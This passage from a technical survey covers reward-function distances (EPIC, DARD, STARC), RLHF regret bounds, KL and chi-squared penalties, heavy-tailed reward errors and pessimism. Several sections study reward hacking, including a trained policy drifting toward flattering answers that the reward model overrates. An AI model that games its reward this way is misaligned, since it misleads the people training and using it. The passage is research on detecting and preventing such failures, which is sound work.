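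Gleave and colleagues observed this in a simulated maze. With random movement supplying the coverage, two methods, one trained on reward labels and the other on comparisons, learned rewards within 0.07 of the true one. Policies trained on these rewards did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward (average returns of −5.5 and −5.6, against −5.2). Two rewards learned by imitating an expert were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and the resulting policies scored −27 and −31. The ordering held fairly well in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The researchers also built a deliberately misleading reward, identical to the true one except for a large prize at a spot that random movement rarely reaches. Its distance was only 0.017, less than that of either good reward, but the policy trained on it scored −30. Mixing random movement with an expert's runs raised the distance to 0.40, which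 revealed the problem.

They also proved a bound. If π_A is optimal for reward R_A and π_B for R_B, then

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ is the overall size of the reward function, and K is large when the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the two policies make often. With 32 states, 4 actions, uniform coverage and γ = 0.95, K can be as high as 4,096, which puts a factor of about 1.3 million in front of the distance. The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does. It will rarely give a usable figure.

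No bound in the other direction can hold in all environments. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, every policy earns the same return, so regret is zero however wrong the learned reward is.

Averaging over transitions that the environment doesn't permit makes the comparison less reliable, because a learned reward has no training data on them. Its scores for a car that teleports across a city, for example, mean little. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), by Blake Wulfe and colleagues, therefore introduced the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which follows EPIC's method but draws next states from the environment's actual transition probabilities. Later work in the same line, such as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), also treats invariance to shaping as crucial.

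DARD only partly solves the problem. Skalse and colleagues give the example of three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two reward functions give zero reward for every move in the cycle and differ only on moves that can't occur. All policies are equally good under each function, yet the DARD distance between the functions is above zero, because one term in its formula can still pair states that never follow each other. Wulfe and colleagues also didn't prove a regret bound for DARD.

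### STARC in three steps

STARC (STAndardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed for a single, specified environment. Computing one takes three steps.

1. **Canonicalise.** Replace each reward function with a standard representative that removes both shaping and redistribution. One way is to fix any policy π, such as acting at random, and compute c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], where S′ is the actual next state and V is what π earns from a given state onward. This is how much better action a is than π's usual behaviour in state s.
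2. **Normalise.** Divide the result by its size, which removes positive scaling.
3. **Measure.** Take the distance between the two normalised functions.

For a single prompt with three responses that π chooses equally often, canonicalising just subtracts the mean. The table shows each step for several learned rewards. It uses Euclidean length for size and half the Euclidean distance for the final comparison, so results range from 0 to 1.

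| Scores for A, B, C | Canonicalised | Normalised | Distance from true reward | Worst-pair regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0 (true) | 4, 2, −6 | 0.53, 0.27, −0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 1000, 800, 0 | 400, 200, −600 | 0.53, 0.27, −0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 30, 5, −20 | 25, 0, −25 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| 10, 8, 11 | 0.33, −1.67, 1.33 | 0.15, −0.77, 0.62 | 0.90 | 1 |
| −10, −8, 0 | −4, −2, 6 | −0.53, −0.27, 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

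The last column gives W, the largest normalised regret from any move between policies that doesn't lower the learned reward. STARC distances are meant to track this quantity. The row with scores 30, 5 and −20 shows that W can be above zero even when the learned reward puts the responses in the right order and a policy that fully optimises it has no regret. Under that learned reward, "always B" and an even mixture of A and C both score 5, but their true values are 8 and 5. Moving from the first to the second therefore loses 3 out of a possible 10.

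In terms of W, a distance d is sound, as defined earlier, if there is a constant U with

W(r*, r̂) ≤ U · d(r*, r̂)

for all pairs of reward functions. It is complete if there is also a constant L, greater than zero, with

W(r*, r̂) ≥ L · d(r*, r̂)

A distance between reward functions is sound if a small value guarantees low regret. It is complete if low regret also guarantees a small distance, so nobody rejects a reward function whose regret is low. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete.

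Any two distances that are both sound and complete are equivalent up to constants. If d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, then L₁d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and swapping the two distances gives the reverse bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have given an essentially complete answer to how to measure the distance between reward functions. This is a strong result about which reward functions count as close in the limit, but the constants depend on the environment and can be large. Two equivalent distances can therefore still differ a lot in how well they predict regret at the sizes that occur in practice.

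### Angles between rewards

The theory can be pictured geometrically. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy makes each transition, with later transitions counting less because of discounting. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that transition. The occupancy measure represents each policy as a point in space, and a reward function gives the direction in which value increases. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, which is a shape with flat sides. With one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are the policies "always A", "always B" and "always C".

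Part of a reward function may point in a direction in which no policy can move, and that part makes no difference. Canonicalising removes it. What remains is the reward's direction within the polytope, and Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC distance is equivalent, up to constants, to the angle between two such directions. The angle between the true reward and the scores 30, 5 and −20 is about 19 degrees. For 10, 8 and 11 it is about 128 degrees, so on the whole the learned reward points the wrong way. (Karwowski and colleagues use this angle to decide when to stop optimising early.)

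The constants vary because the polytope's shape varies. If the polytope is very thin in some direction, two rewards can differ by a wide angle even though the difference has little effect on any policy's return.

Work in robotics shows why projecting onto achievable behaviour is essential. Robotics researchers often write a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as path length and jerkiness, and report the angle between the learned and true weights without any projection. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) tested this measure on a navigating robot, a driving simulator and a robot arm that serves drinks. The correlation between weight alignment and the share of the best achievable reward averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. In one navigation example, the user weighted two features equally, and two estimates erred by the same amount in opposite directions, so they had the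 same alignment. One lost 0.08 of reward and the other lost 0.52. With a different goal location, the estimate that had lost 0.52 produced the best possible path and the other did not.

That reversal is also a reason not to measure regret in only one environment. Wilde and Alonso-Mora found that the correlation between an estimate's relative reward in a training instance and in a test instance was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks.

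### Loss relative to what?

EPIC's bound scales with the size of the reward function, ‖R‖₂, while STARC's scales with the gap between the best and worst policies, max J − min J. Skalse and colleagues argue for the gap, because a loss of reward can only be judged against how much there was to lose. If the best and worst policies differ by barely more than ε, then losing ε is close to the worst possible result, even if the reward function is large by some other measure.

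A reward function can have enormous values that don't affect any policy's return. Suppose two reward functions have small, exactly opposite values on every transition that can happen, and identical, enormous values on transitions that can't. Their EPIC correlation is close to 1 and their distance close to 0, but optimising one gives the worst possible policy under the other. EPIC's regret bound still holds, but ‖R‖₂ is so large that the bound allows even this worst case. Skalse and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment. EPIC isn't complete either. If two functions reward only one action in one state, both rank policies by how often they take that action, but the functions can still have a positive EPIC distance because they divide the reward differently between next states.

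Gleave and colleagues could partly reply that an impossible transition may become possible at deployment, which is why they built EPIC to ignore the environment. So the disagreement is partly about what the evaluator knows. If the evaluator knows the deployment environment, the case against ‖R‖₂ seems decisive to me, or at least I can't see what is gained by including rewards that no policy can collect.

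Dividing by the gap between best and worst has its own weakness, because one very bad response can shrink the normalised regret of other policies. If we add a fourth response, D, with a true reward of −990, the gap grows from 10 to 1,000. The normalised regret of "always C" then falls from 1 to 0.01, even though users get the same useless answers. Suppose a learned reward scores D correctly but ranks the others in reverse, giving A, B, C and D scores of 0, 8, 10 and −990. Its distance from the true reward is only 0.008, yet fully optimising it returns C every time.

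The theorem still holds. The learned reward does steer the policy away from D, which would be most of what mattered if D were a real danger. But a language model can produce any string of text, so its worst policy is presumably appalling, and one that no developer was at risk of releasing. Measured against that policy, almost any ordinary assistant has a normalised regret near zero. Switching back to ‖R‖₂ wouldn't help, because D inflates that too. A developer who cares about ordinary quality could instead divide by the gap between the best policy and the reference policy. If the reference policy returns A and B equally often, that gap is 1, and the regret of "always C" is ten times as large.

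### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues combined different ways to canonicalise, normalise and measure, and compared 223 measures in total, including regret. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and 49,152 pairs of reward functions. Two random reward functions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so they also took 16 steps along the line between each random pair to include functions that were fairly similar. They checked how well each measure correlated with regret.

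| Canonicalisation | Norms for normalising and measuring | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Euclidean | 0.618 |
| EPIC | Euclidean | 0.778 |
| DARD | Euclidean | 0.782 |
| STARC | Euclidean | 0.856 |
| STARC | Sum of absolute values | 0.873 |
| STARC | No normalising, Euclidean distance | 0.146 |

STARC's canonicalisation beat EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms, which is good evidence that removing redistribution helps. But the choice of norms mattered at least as much. EPIC's canonicalisation scored 0.830 with the best norms and 0.052 with the worst, and normalised STARC distances ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 even though the theorem shows they are all equivalent. The highest score, 0.876, came from a variant that removes shaping but not redistribution, and so is not strictly a STARC distance.

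The experiment also used a milder form of regret than the theorems. It compared only the optimal policies for the two rewards, averaged over both directions, rather than the worst pair of policies. This makes the result more relevant to practice, where people optimise the learned reward, but it doesn't test the theorems' guarantee. The 49,152 reward pairs came from 192 random environments, and none of the rewards were learned from human feedback.

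The distance is harder to measure in larger environments because it has to be estimated from samples. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with four others, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 2. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. The other estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, which is enough for choosing between reward models, but a regret bound requires accurate distances. Skalse and colleagues think the estimates are inaccurate because the calculation adds up absolute values, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

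All of these calculations also require the true reward. Gleave and colleagues accept that it is rarely available outside benchmarks and suggest comparing reward models with one another, arguing that a large cluster of similar models from different methods is more likely to be right. This argument seems weak if the methods share training data or the same mistaken assumption about how people choose.

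### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The distances have been most useful so far for proving results about learning methods, such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what someone does rather than from comparisons. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several rewards may fit the same behaviour, and that the assumed link between preferences and behaviour is always somewhat wrong. One common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that people take better actions exponentially more often.

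Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a STARC distance between 0 and 1 to measure how much a slightly wrong assumption can matter. If the algorithm is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or the transition probabilities, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one. They describe 0.5 as nearly perpendicular, though by their formula it is an angle of 60 degrees. Being wrong about the person's level of randomness, however, does not harm the inferred ordering of policies.

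The discount result comes from potential shaping. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.98 can't distinguish rewards that differ by 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the person's true discount factor is 0.99, that difference can change which policies are optimal, and because Φ can be arbitrarily large, its effect can outweigh the true reward. An algorithm that preferred simple rewards might never pick such a Φ. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the class of rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the class still contains the true reward.

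Skalse and Abate also prove that two rewards can be any distance short of 1 apart and still produce very similar behaviour. Under Boltzmann rationality, a small reward and its negative both produce nearly random behaviour, so a tiny error in observing the behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. Someone with such weak preferences loses very little in absolute terms if we get them backwards, but normalising by the gap between best and worst turns this into a total loss. They concede that STARC distances are "quite strong" and that other distances might allow weaker guarantees.

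### Stricter and looser criteria

If the STARC distance between two rewards is zero, they rank every pair of policies the same way in one particular environment. Requiring the same rankings in every environment would be stricter, and would suit someone who doesn't know where the system will be used. Gleave and colleagues illustrate the difference with two rewards on a small grid. If the agent never slips, both rewards have the same optimal path, which runs beside a cliff. If it might slip, the optimal path takes a detour under one reward but not the other. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

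Requiring that two rewards never conflict is almost as strict as requiring that they rank policies identically. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that π has strictly higher expected return under one reward and π′ has strictly higher expected return under the other. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and a change of policy that increases the learned reward's expected return can't lower the true one's. The definition allows ties, so a simplified reward isn't ruled out just because it gives equal expected return to policies that the true reward ranks differently.

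Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only choose whether or not to clean each room, but it becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic half the time then earns 0.5 under both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy.

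Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a pair of rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every policy identically or at least one rates all policies equally. Geometrically, if two rewards point in different directions, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because those policies still leave room to move in every direction. Other kinds of unhackable pairs are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is restricted, for example to a finite list.

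The theorem is less discouraging in practice. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call their definition of unhackability "arguably too strict", because a proxy can count as hackable for undervaluing good behaviour that training would never find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if its reward gives no credit for that. Unhackability is also all or nothing, whereas a distance can show that a learned reward is only slightly wrong.

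A looser standard requires the two rewards to agree only on which policies are optimal. The scores 30, 5 and −20 meet it, since both rewards rank A highest. This is the right standard for someone who fully optimises the learned reward, but it gives no guarantee about a policy whose training stops short of the optimum, as it does in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, sets a still weaker requirement. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and counts a proxy as hackable only if optimising it produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than unhackability. The scores 10, 8 and 11 have a correlation of 0.94 with the true rewards on the reference policy's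 responses, but they are still hackable because the optimised policy returns C, which has a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves.

Whether a result counts as hacking now depends on how good the reference policy was. A learned reward that swaps A and B leads to a policy that always returns B, with a true value of 8. This counts as hacking if the reference policy splits its responses between A and B and earns about 9, but not if it returns all three responses equally often and earns 6. The regret against the best response is 2 in both cases.

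## Why a small reward-model error can leave large regret

Computing a STARC distance requires the true reward for everything a policy could do. Developers can more easily estimate the average error of the learned scores on responses from the reference policy. Theorems about RLHF usually use this average error to bound the regret after optimisation. The bound also depends on how far the trained policy and the comparator policy are from the reference policy.

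### The coverage bound

Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward, so that ε² is the average of (r̂ − r*)² over the reference policy's responses. Let Ĵ be a policy's value under the learned reward, π̂ the policy that maximises Ĵ, and π* the comparator. Adding and subtracting learned values splits the regret into three terms:

Regret = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

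The first term is how much the learned reward underestimates the comparator's value, and the last is how much it overestimates the trained policy's value. The middle term can't be positive because no policy has a higher learned value than π̂, so we can drop it.

Both remaining terms are average errors under a policy other than the reference policy. Weighting each response by the ratio π/π_ref turns them into averages under the reference policy:

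Ĵ(π) − J(π) = E_ref[ (π/π_ref) · (r̂ − r*) ]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. One of these is ε. The other is √C(π), where C(π) = E_ref[(π/π_ref)²] is called the coverage coefficient. Therefore

Regret ≤ ε · (√C(π*) + √C(π̂))

The reference policy has C = 1. A policy that always returns the same response has C = 1/p, where p is the reference policy's probability of returning that response. A high C means poor coverage, because the policy often gives responses that the data rarely contain. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) proves a version of this bound for errors in those differences.

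### One response in a million

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once in a million tries, the reference policy returns a useless response whose true reward is 0 but whose learned reward is 1.1. Every other response has a true and learned reward of 1.

The average error ε is the square root of 1.1²/1,000,000, or only about 0.0011. A test on 10,000 of the reference policy's responses would have a 99% chance of missing the useless one. But a policy that fully optimises the learned reward returns that response every time, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

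The coverage bound is close to the actual regret in this example. The comparator can be the reference policy without the useless response, so C(π*) is almost exactly 1. C(π̂) is a million, and its square root is 1,000. The bound is therefore 0.0011 × (1 + 1,000), or about 1.1. No proof could give a much smaller bound from the same premise, because the learned policy can fail completely even when the average error under the reference policy is only 0.0011.

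### What a KL penalty changes

RLHF normally adds a KL penalty of weight β, and the best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r̂/β). The useless response has a reference probability of one in a million. The other responses all have the same learned reward, so the useless one needs a learned reward higher than theirs by β × ln(999,999), or about 13.8β, to reach half of the probability. Its learned reward is only 0.1 higher, so it gets more than half only if β is below about 0.0072.

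The policy changes abruptly around that point, returning the useless response 2% of the time at β = 0.01 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.005. The safe range for β also depends on how much the learned reward overrates that response. If it scored the response at 2 instead of 1.1, ε would still be only 0.002, but the threshold for β would rise tenfold, to 0.072.

Rarity gives limited protection because the KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making the response a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9β to the advantage it needs.

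Under a strong penalty, the trained policy no longer maximises the learned value, so the middle term of the regret can be positive, up to β times the comparator's KL divergence from the reference policy. A large β therefore prevents the policy from using what the reward model got right, though reducing β too far risks letting the policy exploit the reward model's errors.

### Errors with heavy tails

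The useless response was overrated by 1.1. If errors can be arbitrarily large, a KL penalty may give no protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as the true reward plus an error and studies the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy could raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. This adds at least about 10 to the average learned reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000 adds at least as much, at a divergence of 0.0003. By going further into the tail, a policy can gain any amount of learned reward with almost no divergence. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t),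 this would not work, because raising the chance of an error above 1,000 to 1% would require a divergence of about 10.

So with heavy-tailed errors, the penalised objective has no maximum, however large β is. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy has almost the same true value as that starting model, despite its enormous score.

This result shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL-penalised run would more likely move far from the reference policy, which could still raise the true reward. They worry more about runs that hold the divergence near a fixed target, because this limits the true reward but not the learned reward. Capping the learned reward removes its heavy tail, but can introduce a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards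 would have no incentive to stop a very large loss from growing.

They also prove that if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. This can fail without independence. Suppose true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the learned reward is exact except for responses with true reward between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of true reward and has light tails. Yet if we select responses with higher and higher learned rewards, their average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit, because nearly all extreme scores come from responses with true reward below 1 and large errors.

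To check for heavy tails in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random strings left some doubt. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling scores highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a divergence of more than 13 and gain only a few hundredths of a point. This suggests that heavy tails were not a problem for these models, which are small by today's standards. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

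*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also makes the choice of method depend on the tail, but uses "heavy tail" differently. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and a heavy tail means that many responses score close to 1. In the paper's model, the probability that a score is within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). With κ = 2, 10% of responses score within 0.01 of the maximum, while with κ = 0.25 only one in 100 million does.

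Some systems sample several responses and use the learned reward to choose among them. One analysis of these systems supports aggressive selection, with responses weighted exponentially by score, when top scores are rare. When top scores are common, it supports linear weighting, because the gain from aggressive selection no longer justifies the risk of choosing an overrated response. The proposed method estimates how common top scores are for each prompt and adjusts the weighting to match. It improved on fixed rules in tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference across a range of models. The theory compares upper bounds on regret, so the rule with the smaller bound may not have the smaller regret.

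### Pessimism about untested responses

Another remedy, known as pessimism, is to distrust high scores that rest on little data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, brought it from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets into the theory of RLHF. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. They use the comparisons to construct a set of possible weight vectors that contains the true one with high probability, then choose the policy whose lowest value over this set is highest.

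If the true reward is in the set, the chosen policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value. The method chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so the chosen policy's pessimistic value is at least the comparator's. Regret is therefore at most the gap between the comparator's true and pessimistic values, and this bound no longer depends on the chosen policy's coverage.

In the one-in-a-million example, we can get the same effect by subtracting ε√C(π) from each policy's learned value. Always returning the useless response then scores 1.1 − 1.1 = 0, while never returning it scores about 0.999. The pessimistic choice is correct, and its regret is at most 2ε√C(π*), or about 0.002. (This requires an upper limit on ε, which Zhu and colleagues derive from the number of comparisons and their assumptions about the reward.)

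In one problem with four possible responses, maximising the fitted reward leaves an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every sample size above one. With pessimism, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

This is the maximin rule that Savage rejected, applied to a confidence set. It is easier to defend here because the proof bounds regret as well as worst-case value. The additive constant is still a problem. Zhu and colleagues address it by measuring each policy's value relative to a reference set of features, which can change how cautious the method is about a given policy. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the features that appear most often in the data.

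Their method doesn't transfer directly to neural networks. They thought that InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the reference policy served a similar purpose, but Huang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too weak for this and replace it with one based on χ²-divergence. This divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so penalising it directly limits the coverage coefficient in the bound. When rewards range from 0 to R, a response's probability can grow by a factor of up to about e^(R/β) under a KL penalty, but only about 1 + R/β under the χ² penalty. In the one-in-a-million example with β = 0.005, the KL-penalised policy nearly always returns the useless response, while the χ²-penalised policy returns it about twice in 100,000 tries.

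An example with four responses, A, B, C and D, illustrates the difference. Suppose the data contain n comparisons, and the reference policy returns A half the time, B and C each with probability 1/(2n), and D otherwise. A is worth 0.5 and D is worth 0. Either B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, or the reverse. With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither B nor C ever appears. The data then contain no evidence about which of them is good, and the fitted reward may be higher for the wrong one.

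Because of the missing data, no method can reliably match the better of B and C here, but one can hope to do about as well as A. If the fitted reward is wrong and β is 0.072 or less, the KL-penalised policy returns A less than half the time and its regret against A is at least 0.25. A larger β makes the policy return D too often, and in a more elaborate construction every choice of β fails. With a suitable χ² penalty, regret against A shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the KL-penalised policy fails to match A because of the choice of penalty.

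Huang and colleagues implement this with a one-line change to Direct Preference Optimization, which has no separate reward model. Their guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the comparator policy, but the best β also depends on that coverage, and they don't know how to choose β from data. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead builds the caution into the reward model.

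Pessimism removes the trained policy's coverage from the bound, but the comparator's coverage has to stay. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that any method of choosing responses with an imperfect reward model has regret of at least ¼ε√C in some cases, where C is the largest coverage coefficient allowed for the comparator and is at least 16. For instance, if ε is 0.01 and the comparator always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 tries, no method can guarantee a regret below 0.25. A guarantee against the best possible policy is therefore weak if the reference policy almost never gives that policy's responses. The paper applies the result to best-of-N, which samples N responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward.

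### The whole policy or only its first choice

Pessimism may be unnecessary when regret is measured against a different comparator. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure KL-regularised regret, which uses the best policy after the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy gives any response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times the probability that the reference policy gives it. The reference policy's data therefore cover every policy that could be optimal, so optimising the fitted reward with the KL penalty, which they call greedy sampling, is enough without pessimism.

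Under the assumptions of each theorem, Kang's temperature-zero regret, which scores only the top-ranked response, falls faster as data accumulate:

| Setting | KL-regularised regret | Temperature-zero regret |
|---|---|---|
| Online, total over T rounds | O(log T) | O(1) |
| Offline, after n comparisons | O(1/n) | Exponentially small in n |

O(·) gives the rate of growth or decline and ignores constant factors. The KL-regularised results come from Wu and colleagues, and the temperature-zero results come from Kang.

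KL-regularised regret equals β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the best regularised policy, so it reaches zero only when every probability is correct. For small reward errors, it grows with the square of the error. With n samples, the typical error shrinks as 1/√n, so the regret shrinks as 1/n. Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives a total that grows as log T.

Temperature-zero regret is zero as soon as the right response ranks first. If that response leads the others by a fixed margin, only a fairly large error can displace it, and the probability of such an error falls exponentially with more data. Exponentially shrinking losses add up to a finite total, however long learning continues. An earlier paper, *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024), also addresses the problem of finding the best action in each state, for rewards that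 are linear in known features.

As with Wang and colleagues' bound, the constants in Wu and colleagues' offline guarantee can be enormous. The number of comparisons it requires contains the factor (6/β)·e^(2/β + 1), which is about 120 at β = 1 and 79 billion at β = 0.1. Their theorem doesn't conflict with the failure of the KL penalty in the example with A, B, C and D, because at n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, the term e^(2/β) alone is about a trillion. That makes 1,000 comparisons far too few for the guarantee to apply. In their simulations, greedy sampling did nearly as well as methods that deliberately explore, but they used six responses and β = 1, where the exponential factor is small.

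Kang's constants can be worse. Suppose the only candidates are the true reward and the mistaken reward from the one-in-a-million example, with one good response instead of many. Kang's upper bound on expected regret then falls below 1 only after more than 10¹⁶ comparisons, though tens of millions would probably be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

### Realisability and the margin

All these learning guarantees assume realisability, which means that the class of functions the learner can fit contains the true one. This assumption can fail even for a large neural network that can approximate many functions. If two groups of raters want different things, their pooled choices generally don't fit the Bradley–Terry model with any single reward. More data then give a more precise estimate of the wrong function, so the error ε stops shrinking, and poor coverage can still magnify what remains.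 Wu and colleagues also prove their rates for general preferences, which don't have to come from a reward, but their class must still contain the true preference function.

Kang's margin assumption, a fixed gap between the best response and the runner-up, is harder to accept, because every reward function in the fitted class must satisfy it. If two settings of a neural network's weights favour different responses to the same prompt, then gradually changing one setting into the other must produce a tie between the top two responses at some point, which violates the assumption. So the margin can hold throughout such a class only if all its members agree on the best response, and then there is nothing to learn. The theorem can apply to a finite list of well-separated candidate reward functions, but hardly to the reward models that companies train.

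Kang acknowledges that the class of reward functions fitted in his own simulation violates the margin condition, because it includes one that scores every response equally. He ensured a margin only for the true reward, by generating random problems until one had a gap of at least 0.2 for all 20,000 prompts. The 47th problem was the first to qualify, even though each had only six possible responses. Its smallest gap was 0.27, at which a person would prefer the better response about 57% of the time.

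The main idea may hold under a weaker assumption. If the true reward has a margin and the data cover every response, small enough errors can't change the winner, whatever the other candidates look like. Kang's simulation is consistent with this. Over the first 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve explained 88% of the variation in log regret, compared with 66% for a curve proportional to 1/n. Exact ties between good answers would also matter little, because choosing one over another adds no regret. A prompt with many responses that range smoothly from excellent to slightly worse is more difficult. Regret would probably be small there, but there is no reason to expect it to vanish exponentially.

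### Would training find the bad response?

One objection to worst-case bounds is that they ignore what training tends to learn. The one-in-a-million example puts the only error in the most harmful place. In the example with A, B, C and D, two rewards fit the data equally well, and the learner fails only if it picks the wrong one. A real reward model generalises from similar responses, so it might well give an unfamiliar bad answer a low score. Huang and colleagues, who proved the lower bound of ¼ε√C, say that average squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, so their bounds may be conservative.

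If errors are independent of true reward and both follow normal distributions with the same variance, a response that scores 4 points above average has an expected true reward 2 points above average. Half of the apparent improvement is real, so choosing higher scores continues to help. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain RLHF's success so far, which suggests that the kinds of errors reward models make also matter.

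Training may also fail to find an error that the exact optimum would exploit, because a typical algorithm reinforces only the responses it samples. If it sampled one response to each of the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's final training stage, it would have about a 3% chance of sampling a response with a one-in-a-million probability.

The standard reply is that optimisation searches for errors rather than sampling them at random, because training on the learned reward moves the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates. The search can also cover many more responses than the test. A developer can score a million responses automatically, which gives a 63% chance of finding the useless one, but would rarely pay people to judge that many. A policy can also reach a rare response gradually. If slightly more flattering answers score slightly higher, training can make them more common and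 then find more extreme versions, until the policy often gives answers that the reference policy almost never gave.

This reply seems right for strong optimisation, but it doesn't show that every reward model contains an error worth finding. We can't tell whether a particular model does from a small average error under the reference policy. Fresh judgements of the trained policy's own responses are much more informative. The term for overrating the trained policy is at most the average size of the error on those responses, with no coverage coefficient multiplying it. If a policy always returns the useless response, a single honest judgement of its output reveals the problem.

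## Theorems that use win rate or average user welfare instead

Every regret bound so far assumes that each response has a true numerical reward, which nobody observes in RLHF. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a meaningful numerical reward exists when comparisons are the only evidence for it. They think comparisons may establish only an ordering of responses.

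The Bradley–Terry model infers the sizes of reward differences from how often people prefer one response to another, so a 99% preference implies a larger difference than a 60% preference. But the sizes depend on the curve that the model assumes, and larger differences are harder to estimate. People choose the worse response about once in 3,000 comparisons when the reward difference is 8, and about once in 22,000 when it is 10, so telling 8 from 10 takes thousands of judgements of a single pair.

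This doubt applies mainly to conversation, advice and creative writing. If the response is a mathematical proof or a computer program, a checker can often mark it right or wrong, and the true reward is 1 or 0.

### Win rate and win-rate regret

If only the ordering is real, we can still measure how often a policy's responses beat those of a rival. Sriraman and Block use the reference policy as the rival and define

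Win rate(π) = P(r*(y) > r*(y′)) + ½ · P(r*(y) = r*(y′))

where y comes from π and y′ from the reference policy. The reference policy's own win rate is therefore 50%. Win-rate regret is the comparator's win rate minus that of the policy obtained.

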